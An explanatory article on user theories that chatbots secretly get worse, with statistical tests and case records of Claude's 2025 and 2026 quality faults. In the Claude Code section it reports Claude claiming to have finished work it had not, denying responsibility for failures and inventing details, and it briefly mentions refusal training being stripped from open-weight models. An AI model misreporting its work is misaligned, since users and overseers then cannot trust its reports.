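Much of this protest contains no claim that a benchmark could test. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and felt that a bond was gone, and an English-speaking user who found that the new model struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. A reasoning test could show that the second user was mistaken, but it has no bearing on the first user's loss. The demand "They should have let us choose" would be reasonable even if GPT-5 were better at everything.

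Observers can also explain users' complaints in ways that no evidence could disprove. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that research on AI companions supports interpreting #Keep4o as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Many of the protesters may have been grieving, but if every complaint from an attached user counts as grief, no complaint can be evidence that the model got worse. The paper reports that no published study had measured whether the newer models were actually colder, and it set out to do so.

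### The "real" model behind the filters

Some users who miss an old model believe that the "real" one is still there, hidden by filters or safety training. In most of the #Keep4o posts that Lai quotes, users instead say that a companion's identity depended on GPT-4o itself, as in "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." On that view, removing GPT-4o removed Rui, and OpenAI could bring him back by restoring the model.

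A Reddit user quoted by Li, Ma and colleagues came closer to the suppression theory. The user compared an update to watching a friend "being slowly lobotomized" until nobody could reach the friend's "inner spark", and was unsure whether the spark was still there. That uncertainty leaves room for evidence, but it is hard to say what would count, since the theory can explain both a lively chatbot (the spark has broken through) and a dull one (the spark is trapped).

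The same problem arises when someone asks a chatbot to drop its restrictions and speak as its true self. If it replies that it is a prisoner of its training, a believer takes this as the hidden self speaking. If it refuses or denies having a hidden self, the believer concludes that a filter is blocking the true answer. Both replies are easy to explain without a hidden self, because models learn from text that includes many stories about trapped machines, and further training teaches them to follow a user's lead in some conversations and to decline in others.

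As with a company's denials, a believer can't count both replies as support. Believers could avoid this mistake by saying before the conversation which reply would count against their theory.

Giving users back what they asked for may not settle the matter either. Overall opinion on Reddit improved after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. But Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase one post as saying that OpenAI had supplied something that looked like GPT-4o but wasn't, and that its soul was still gone. GPT-5.1 was a different model, so the writer was partly right. A blind comparison could test whether the writer could tell the two models apart. If the writer couldn't but still insisted that the soul was missing, the claim would no longer be about anything in the answers.

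Lin rejects the idea of a neutral core because of how companies train models. They first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune the same weights on examples of good responses and on people's judgments of which answers are better.

Fine-tuning, which turned a text predictor into a conversational assistant, also produced much of what users miss about GPT-4o, including at least part of its warmth. Undoing all of that training would not free the companion, because it would remove the habits that made the model seem like one. The resulting model would continue any text it received, and could sound like a friend, a villain or an instruction manual depending on the prompt.

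Some of what users notice is easier to remove, including the separate safety filters and the system prompts and sampling settings that Lin notes contribute to the familiar "assistant voice". People have also stripped the refusals out of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while keeping most of the models' knowledge. Refusal training can therefore be easier to reverse than "not removable" suggests. But they did it by changing the weights again, which produced another modified model rather than uncovering an original one.

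Lin proposes checking which behaviors change when fine-tuning is added or removed but the external filters stay the same. Researchers can do this for an open-weight model by comparing its versions before and after fine-tuning. Only the company can make the full comparison for ChatGPT or Claude. Someone could therefore check a user's claim that "a filter blocks this answer", but not a belief in a self that leaves no trace.

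### Why counting complaints is not enough

All of the large collections depend on who chose to post. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that the Reddit users they studied are probably more technical than most chatbot users, and that AI may have written some of the posts. Results also depend on the forum. On forums devoted to Claude, 37% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative, compared with 29% elsewhere. People who follow a product closely may notice more faults, or may go to its forum mainly when something breaks.

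Labeling posts with software also introduces errors. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared their software with three human readers on 150 posts. The software labeled 51 posts as negative, while the majority of readers labeled 42 as negative. If the software overcounts negative posts to the same degree in every period, the trends will still be roughly right even though the negative share is too high.

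The theme labels are harder to interpret. The software had 236 themes but checked each post against only the 13 or so it had proposed for that post's batch. A post about declining quality could miss that label because its batch had no such theme, so part of a theme's rise or fall may depend on which batches included it. The same grievance can also appear under different labels over time. Before Claude Opus 4.1 came out, complaints about the coming weekly limits fell under pricing and limits. Once the limits took effect, many appeared under inconsistent behavior or disappointed expectations.

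Even perfect labels would not be enough to show whether a user's theory is unfalsifiable, because the decline theme applies to any post that mentions someone noticing a drop. Someone who suspects a bad setting and someone who is certain of a plot get the same label. In the weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.1, 14% of the posts with this label were positive about the model.

Rahimzadeh's and Dai's groups also analyzed only the posts that start threads. Believers usually meet counterarguments in the replies, so these studies leave out the exchanges that matter most. Li, Ma and colleagues collected comments, but they extracted separate risks from them and did not track what any one person said as new evidence appeared.

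### What a coder would have to record

To show that someone holds a theory irrefutably, a researcher would have to study that person's encounters with contrary evidence. For each encounter, a coder could record:

- the claim as the person first stated it, with the symptom, model, date, suspected cause and supposed motive noted separately
- anything the person said in advance about what would change their mind
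- the contrary evidence and how strong it was, since ten prompts deserve less weight than 200 tasks
- whether the person answered it, because silence may only mean that they had left the thread
- how they answered: by giving up the claim, narrowing it, finding a specific fault in the test, adding a protective assumption, or treating the result as further proof
- whether an added assumption predicted anything new, and how the person responded if someone tested it.

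Suppose a user writes that Gemini has become worse at coding since May, and someone reruns 200 old tasks and finds no drop. If the user objects that the tasks were too easy, the researcher classifying the posts should record a specific criticism, which may well be right. If the user then rejects the same result from harder tasks, and again from tests run through ordinary user accounts, the repeated rejections form a pattern that could not be seen in one angry post.

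Even that pattern could have an innocent explanation, since a stubborn person may reject three results and accept a fourth. Recording how the same user treats evidence that supports their claim would help. Someone who dismisses 200 tasks as too few but accepts a stranger's single screenshot is applying a double standard. The coder should also judge the user's reasoning without knowing whether Google had changed the model, because whether a claim is true doesn't show how well the user defended it.

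Researchers would need to sample disputes rather than complaints and follow accounts across threads, which raises privacy problems that counting posts mostly avoids. They could also interview some users and ask what would change their minds. They would need to compare the answers with what those users did when they saw such evidence, since people can easily name a test and then reject its result.

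## Experiments and measurements that test users' theories

Reading disputes closely can show how people defend a theory, but finding out whether it is true requires measuring the models. Two of the best-known early attempts date from 2023, and critics soon objected to their design.

### Does ChatGPT take a winter break?

In late 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. One proposed explanation was that it did less work in December.

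Rob Lynch, who worked at the legal data company UniCourt, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. He sent the same programming task every time, with a date in either May or December in the system prompt. In the results Willison quotes, the 477 May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 December answers averaged 4,086, about 5% fewer. Lynch used a standard statistical check, the t-test, to estimate how often a gap this wide would appear if the date had no effect, and the result was less than once in four million such experiments.

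Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that a t-test assumes the data follow a bell curve, which the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. But TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports that someone else reproduced Lynch's result.

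Arawjo's objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average length of 477 answers roughly follows a bell curve even when the individual lengths don't, unless a few answers are extremely long. His failure to find the difference matters more, but how much depends on how many answers he collected. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a repeat would need about 140 answers per date to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference.

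Lynch used only one task, which is a bigger weakness. Small changes to a prompt can alter the length of answers, so comparing March with October might also have produced a gap. Testing all twelve months on many tasks would show whether December stands out. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the effect was small and could be due to chance. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven.

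Even a real effect of 5% would explain little, because 212 characters is only a few lines of code and users were complaining about work the model hadn't done at all. OpenAI said it had not updated the model since November 11, and side effects of that update could explain later complaints without any seasonal effect. Two predictions could distinguish the seasonal theory from this explanation. If the seasonal theory is right, developers who leave the date out of the system prompt should see no winter decline, and ChatGPT should recover in January without any change to the model.

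### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

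But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A user in *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, made the same objection and proposed testing 50 primes and 50 other numbers, running each 10 to 50 times.

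Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor had judged all the versions equally poor, but the results may not conflict, because the two groups chose different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. A model that tried a few small factors and guessed "prime" if none worked would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

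Much of the fall in accuracy came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote about four, enough for "[No]". When the researchers removed the instruction, the March version's accuracy dropped to 59.6% and the June version's hardly changed.

A second math task shows this more clearly. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. When told to think step by step, the March version of GPT-4 got 83.6% right and the June version got 35.2%. Without that instruction, the March version got about 27% right and the June version about 32%. The June version did worse only when asked to show its working, which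 it had stopped doing.

That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that the study had found changed behavior but no evidence of lost capability. They also pointed out that the coding test checked only whether the whole output would run as a program. The June version had started adding text around its code, so its answers failed even if the code was correct.

Their distinction can protect a belief too. "The ability is still there" is untestable until someone says which prompt should bring it out.

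The study showed that GPT-4 was a different product in June than in March. It compared two versions that OpenAI openly offered as different, so it could not detect a secret change. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that his group was not alleging that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model.

### Tips and threats

Two other popular theories are that a model gives better answers when users offer it a tip and when they threaten it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin endorsed threatening models in May 2025. Search Engine Journal reports that researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested both theories that year.

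In tests with difficult multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt did not meaningfully improve overall scores. On single questions, however, it sometimes raised accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 35. Some of those swings may be chance, since the largest of many differences can look impressive even when the prompt has no effect. Either way, they help explain why people keep believing the theories. Someone who threatens a chatbot once and gets a much better answer has seen a real improvement, but the same threat could easily have made the next answer worse.

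### How many tasks a test needs

A fall as large as GPT-4's on the prime numbers is easy to detect. About 30 numbers for each version would usually be enough. Small declines take far more work. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, a tester needs roughly this many independent tasks in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or about 2,940 tasks per period. A volunteer with 200 tasks per period would detect that fall about 11% of the time.

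Running the same tasks in both periods can reduce the number needed to detect a decline. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The method counts only "flips", the tasks where one run succeeded and the other failed. If the model is as good as before, a flip is equally likely to go either way. A decline shows up as more flips from right to wrong than chance would explain.

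The Amazon group ran 25,282 questions on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and on a version that stored some of its working memory at lower precision. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. Their figures imply that about 2,280 answers changed, roughly 1,240 from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 50,000 trials. On a larger Llama model, the method detected a drop of just 0.3 percentage points.

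With this method, the number of tasks needed to detect a fall from 80% to 77% depends on how often tasks flip. If 10% flip, about 870 tasks are enough, each run once in each period. If a third flip, as they would if success on one run didn't help predict success on the next, the method doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. Testers can also drop tasks that never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a set of 12,032 questions ten times, and 5,604 gave the same result every time.

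Flips are common even when nothing is wrong. Running the unchanged Llama model again flipped its answers to 1.3% of the questions, and moving it to different hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. One lower-precision version flipped 8.7% with no detectable loss of accuracy. So a user who posts a saved prompt that used to work and now fails has found one flip, but needs many more prompts to show that the model has declined.

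Large numbers of users create a different problem, because some will see many failures by chance even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a million people each give a model 20 tasks, and it has a constant 80% success rate. The average person sees four failures. The chance that any given person sees ten or more is about 0.0026, so about 2,600 people will. Each of them has reasonable grounds for suspicion, since the odds against seeing that many failures were nearly 400 to 1.

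The unlucky users can check whether the model has got worse by trying 20 new tasks of the same kind. If it hasn't changed, only about seven of the 2,600 will have ten or more failures again, compared with about a quarter of them if its success rate has fallen to 60%.

### Daily scores and the July dip

Most benchmarks run once, when a company releases a model, so they miss later changes. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes about 100 short tests that can be repeated daily because a full run costs less than $50. Models have to name a bird from a photograph, decode a word, or list the stops between two stations on a transit map. The researchers ran most models every day and the most expensive ones less often. Between August 17 and 31, 2026, every model's score moved a little from day to day and some models changed places in the ranking, but no model's score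 rose or fell steadily.

In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 75% on July 26, its highest result so far, but its score fell back the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that such changes may have made the model worse.

The evidence linking the dip to OpenAI's change is thin. A record score usually includes some luck, so the next one tends to be lower. On about 100 pass-or-fail tests, chance can easily move a score by up to four points either way. The trial lasted nine days, and the dip came a day after the record. To connect the dip with the change, the researchers would need to know when the change took effect and compare several days of results from before and after it, test by test.

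The scoring also counts a right answer with an extra sentence as a failure, and Anthropic's models often added explanations despite instructions not to. A score could therefore fall because a model had started adding more text, the same problem that affected the test of GPT-4's code.

### When the judges change

Benchmarks compare answers with a fixed key, but users judge by whether an answer satisfies them, and people can become harder to satisfy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this change on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for the better answer, a tie, or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

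The researchers kept 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model should have changed. Each model was either a dated version that its company described as fixed, or an open-weight model published in a single version. Many pairs of models met repeatedly over several months, so the researchers could check whether people judged the same pair more harshly as time went on. Their main equation was:

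chance of a "both are bad" vote = α + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own α, which accounts for the quality of its two models, so β measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

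In 2024, when voters chose one answer, they picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January. If a company had weakened one model while its rivals stayed the same, that model should have started losing more often.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tested other explanations for the rise by repeating the calculation on votes that each rival cause should not have affected.

| Possible cause | Votes or comparison used | Rise per month, in points |
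| --- | --- | --- |
| People asked harder questions | Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Companies altered their fixed versions | Pairs of open-weight models | 2.12 |
| The website changed | Only periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Harsher voters replaced lenient ones | The same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |

People who first voted in 2024 were also more likely to reject both answers than people who first voted in 2023, even on their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model did not make voters harsher on their next vote, so the effect of seeing better models seems to build up slowly. The researchers think people's standards rose as AI in general improved. The models on the site in August 2024 were much better than those of May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often, 20.6% of the time compared with 19.4% in May 2023.

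The public record of votes doesn't include the prompts, so people may have asked harder questions in ways that the site's difficulty labels missed. For harder questions to explain the whole rise, the prompts would have to predict votes about twelve times as well as the recorded features did. The record also identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. It can't show whether people wanted more from an answer or just became better at spotting flaws.

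Of the 18 most frequently judged models, 17 showed a significant rise, and the trend in other models' results accounted for most of each model's own trend. For nerfing to explain this, many companies would have had to secretly weaken their "fixed" model versions at about the same pace, including models whose weights anyone could download.

The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Chen, Zheng and Zhu left out 23 model names that companies could silently point to a new model, because they needed models that stayed the same. People who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the app usually get a product that can change in this way. The study shows that complaints about an unchanged model increase over time, so an increase alone isn't enough to show a decline. It can't be used to determine whether the product someone uses has changed.

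### A change on Grok's website

Researchers usually test models through the API because it is easier to automate, while most people use a website or an app. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested both kinds of access and recorded an unannounced change in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

In one experiment, chatbots were asked to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. One statement stretched real ideas from evolutionary biology into the claim that ethnic groups have genetic interests that migration erodes, a view mainstream biologists reject. The other two were controls, one well established and one long refuted, and every model rated both correctly.

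Between October 27 and November 3, 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave the ethnic claim scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Between November 8 and 11, its scores ranged only from 70 to 75. Through the API, Grok 4 averaged 24.8 in both periods. On November 7, Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of any change.

This is hard to attribute to chance, since scores that had ranged over 82 points suddenly stayed within five. The test doesn't show which layer changed. The system prompt may have changed, or the website may have started routing requests to a different version, Grok 4 Fast, which scored exactly 70 through the API later that month, close to the website's new average of 71.

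The gap between website and API later reversed. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but on the website it answered zero in 13 of 15 runs. Other companies' models also answered differently on the website and through the API. In November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 every time through the API.

Anyone checking Grok through the API in early November would have found nothing and might have told worried users that they were imagining things. So "your test doesn't cover what I use" can be a fair objection, and testers should answer it by testing the website. These results still give little support to the theory of nerfing, because they concern ratings of one political claim rather than general answer quality, and the first two rounds were exploratory.

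### Testing which model is answering

Some users suspect that a company has swapped the model itself. GardenBench includes a daily prompt for each model to name itself, but a model can give the wrong name even when no one has replaced it. Comparing many answers is a more reliable test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts many times to the service under suspicion and to a trusted copy of the model. They then measure how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. If S stands for average similarity, the test calculates:

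D = S(service, service) + S(trusted, trusted) − 2 × S(service, trusted)

If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and D will be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be chance, a tester can pool the answers, shuffle their source labels at random many times, and count how often the shuffled labels give a D at least as large.

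The test typically detected about 77% of alterations such as quantization, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers differed from those produced by Meta's published weights.

This is good evidence that what users get under a model's name can vary, but a difference doesn't mean the answers are worse. It could also come from a new system prompt, a bug or a harmless change in precision. The test works less well if a service sends only one request in ten to another model, because most answers will still match.

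Outsiders have no trusted copy of GPT or Claude to compare with. They can compare this month's answers with ones they saved earlier, or the website with the API, but these comparisons can show only that something differs, not what. The web page that identifies models by the random numbers they produce most often works similarly. Its accuracy depends on its reference samples, which go out of date when a company updates a model.

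### Causes that users may miss

A model can also get worse for one person because of what is already in the conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three small or older models 48 math problems, revealing each problem a piece at a time. One version kept the model's earlier replies in the conversation, and the other kept only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its replies included and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with them and 17 without. Llama-4 Scout solved 41 with them and 46 without, but that difference could be due to chance.

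Longer conversations reduced accuracy more. In a second experiment, the models had to track quantities such as budgets and inventories over 100 messages. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty messages, even though the questions were no harder. It stayed 52 to 59 points higher when the model received a correct summary of the current figures instead of the whole conversation. The wrong answers remained fluent and mostly consistent with one another, so a user might not notice when the errors began.

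Newer models may perform better, but anyone who keeps one chat open for weeks would still need to rule this out before blaming the company. Forums often advise starting a new chat, and Şenol's comparison suggests how to turn that advice into a test. The user can ask the same question several times in the old chat and in new ones, including all the necessary facts each time, and count the failures in each.

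People's requests also change. Someone who began with short scripts and now asks for whole applications will see more failures from the same model. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small models on real chatbot prompts and tested them on prompts from later months, other groups of users or other places. In one example, a GPT-4o judge compared two models on prompts from a later month. The model trained on early prompts lost 53% of the comparisons to one whose training included more recent ones, and tied 15%.

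The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is an average of such defeats, not a 73% fall in accuracy. About two thirds of the comparisons involved different users or places rather than different dates. The effect of changes in users' requests on ChatGPT or Claude is unknown, but users can check their own case by rerunning their old prompts.

### What a believer could still say

These methods can refute specific theories, though each result leaves room for a new protective assumption.

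| Theory | Result that would count against it | Possible reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has become worse since spring | The same tasks improve as often as they fail | The tasks miss the skill that declined |
| The company weakens the model at busy hours | Scores are the same at busy and quiet hours | The company spared the testers' accounts |
| The company has swapped in another model | Old and new answers have the same distribution | It swaps the model for only some requests |
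| The model is lazy in December | December doesn't stand out among the twelve months | It happens in the app but not through the API |

Testers can rule out some of these replies in advance. GardenBench keeps its questions private, which makes it harder for a company to train on them or treat them differently. But it sends the same questions every night at 2 a.m. Eastern time, so it can't test the theory about busy hours, and a company could in principle recognize them. New tasks sent from ordinary accounts at varying hours would avoid both problems.

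Testing cannot reveal a motive. Scarso and colleagues showed that Grok's website had changed, but a bug, a deliberate policy or a cost saving could have produced the same scores.

Believers can also say that the decline is too small for the test to detect, which is always possible. If a model scored 80% on each of two sets of 2,940 tasks, it could still have become about two points worse between them. But that is one extra failure in every fifty tasks, which hardly anyone would notice in everyday use, so believers who make this argument can no longer say the decline is why so many people are complaining.

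## Case records: user complaints compared with companies' explanations

Outside tests can show that a service has changed, but not why. Sometimes the company later publishes an explanation, which people can compare with what users had believed. Anthropic published long explanations in September 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI has explained its changes more briefly.

### Claude in August and September 2025

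Complaints about Claude's coding grew in late August 2025. The Decoder quotes a Reddit user who wrote that Claude "ignored its own plan and messed up the code", and others said it lied about changes it had made. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling the model, while others thought the company had switched to quantized versions.

Anthropic explained the faults in stages. By August 30 it had admitted the 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4.1. Its status notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported two bugs in other models on September 9 and added Opus 3 to the list on September 12. The full account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), followed on September 17 and described three overlapping faults.

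One was a routing error that, from August 5, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

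The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a person's requests went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests go wrong. If those 800 bad requests were scattered at random, they would affect about 550 people, most of them only once or twice. If they came in runs of 20, they would affect only 40 people, who would see Claude fail repeatedly, while the other 960 could truthfully say it was working fine.

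On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused a different fault. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code.

The remaining fault affected how the software chose each token. Before choosing one, the software discards the least likely candidates. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most likely ones, and its mistakes were supposed to involve only improbable tokens. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August 2025, when engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could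 succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

The theory that Anthropic cuts quality when demand is high predicts that answers will be worst when Claude is busiest. By Anthropic's figures, the routing error peaked on the Sunday of the US Labor Day weekend, when programmers were probably sending fewer requests than usual. Those figures come from the company under suspicion, but users with dated logs could have checked whether their own worst sessions fell at busy times.

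Users would have learned less by comparing platforms. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's. Those low rates fit an error in Anthropic's own routing, but a shortage of Anthropic's own computers might also have spared Amazon and Google customers.

Users who blamed cost-cutting were closer to the truth than Anthropic's denial might suggest. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its efforts to run Claude efficiently did lower quality, though by the company's account unintentionally. A change meant to manage load had made the routing error worse, and the approximate method was used to save computing time. Anthropic later switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

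Anthropic also had a plausible motive for rationing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying the company had capacity problems through much of July and August.

In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blogger noted that new usage limits had arrived on August 28, in the middle of the decline. The blogger told Anthropic to prove that the limits and the decline were unrelated by publishing its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later, Anthropic's postmortem gave the percentages and many of the dates. But the blogger had also suggested that Anthropic might have degraded quality to manage load and "then lied about it". No document from Anthropic could refute that, because a company willing to lie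 about its motive could also publish false percentages.

Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so its explanation for that model's problems is partly a guess. On Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site, Mike Hearn criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of a program. Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

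### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Axios reports that by April 2026, Claude users on X, GitHub and Reddit were exchanging anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. According to VentureBeat, some called the change "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In early April she wrote on GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering." PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that she dated the decline to February. She said Claude now ignored instructions, suggested incorrect fixes and claimed to have finished work it hadn't.

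Her post included an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions between January 30 and April 1, based on the logs of a programmer, Ben Vanik. Claude wrote the text, which Vanik also published separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited in the early sessions, and 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Vanik had also written a script to catch Claude stopping early or denying responsibility for a failure. The script was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before that.

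Between March 5 and 12, Claude Code gradually stopped showing the text of the model's reasoning. On March 8, the day the hidden share passed half, someone independently reported a drop in quality. The analysis's proposed explanation was that Claude was reasoning less than before, and that hiding the text had kept users from noticing.

The analysis estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from a signature, a string of characters attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks whose text was still visible, longer reasoning had longer signatures (a correlation of 0.97). By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 once all the text was hidden. Claude's reasoning therefore became shorter before the text disappeared, so hiding the text probably didn't cause the decline,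 though it may have concealed it.

### Weak points in the analysis

The comparison has a small baseline. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and about 14,900 between March 8 and 23, and Vanik said that Claude had deleted his January logs. He had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The gap between 6% and 34% is too large to be due to chance, but different work could explain part of it.

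One widely repeated figure, an 80-fold rise in requests to the model from February to March, is less reliable. The same table lists 5,608 prompts from Vanik in February but only 1,498 requests. Since every prompt needs at least one request, the February logs must be missing many requests. The script's count is also doubtful, because Vanik added each phrase to its list after an incident in which Claude had used it, so the script will find more matches in bad sessions.

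The analysis also tested a community theory that quality was worst during US working hours. After March 8, estimated reasoning was 18% shorter outside those hours, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The analysis still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, but moved the supposed shortage to the early evening. It argued that time of day now mattered more because median estimated reasoning in the best hour was 8.8 times that in the worst, up from 2.6 times before. But the best hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

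A theory about server load can survive any result if its supporters decide afterwards which hours were busy. Longer reasoning at night would have confirmed the theory, but when reasoning was shorter at night, they revised their idea of when the servers were busy. A fair test would have required setting the busy hours in advance, preferably from independent traffic figures.

### Anthropic's first reply

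Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News on April 6 as bcherny. He said that the new setting only hid the reasoning from the screen and did not change how much Claude reasoned. He also told users how to restore summaries of the reasoning, so they could test his claim. If quality had reliably returned with the summaries, the claim would have been wrong.

Cherny named two other changes. Since February 9, Claude Opus 4.6 had used what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons on each turn. In early March, Claude Code's default reasoning effort dropped to medium. Only the February change came early enough to explain shorter reasoning in late February.

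He suggested that the missing text might have misled Claude when it analyzed the logs. That could apply to the claims about reasoning, but not to the count of files read and edited, which didn't depend on that text.

Cherny closed the GitHub issue as completed. About five hours after his first reply, he reported that he had read five transcripts from another user and that all of them had already used high effort. Claude had invented details, such as a software version, on turns where it produced no reasoning, while turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off. The user tried that and still got poor results, but someone else said turning it off made a huge difference. Neither had a controlled comparison, and five transcripts from someone reporting failures can't show how common the problem was.

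### The April 23 postmortem

Anthropic's postmortem blamed three changes to Claude Code and related products.

| Change | In effect | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | March 4 to April 1 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | The last seven days |
| System prompt instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | None |

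Anthropic meant the software to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic believes the bug also caused complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because each deletion forced the system to process text it would otherwise have had stored.

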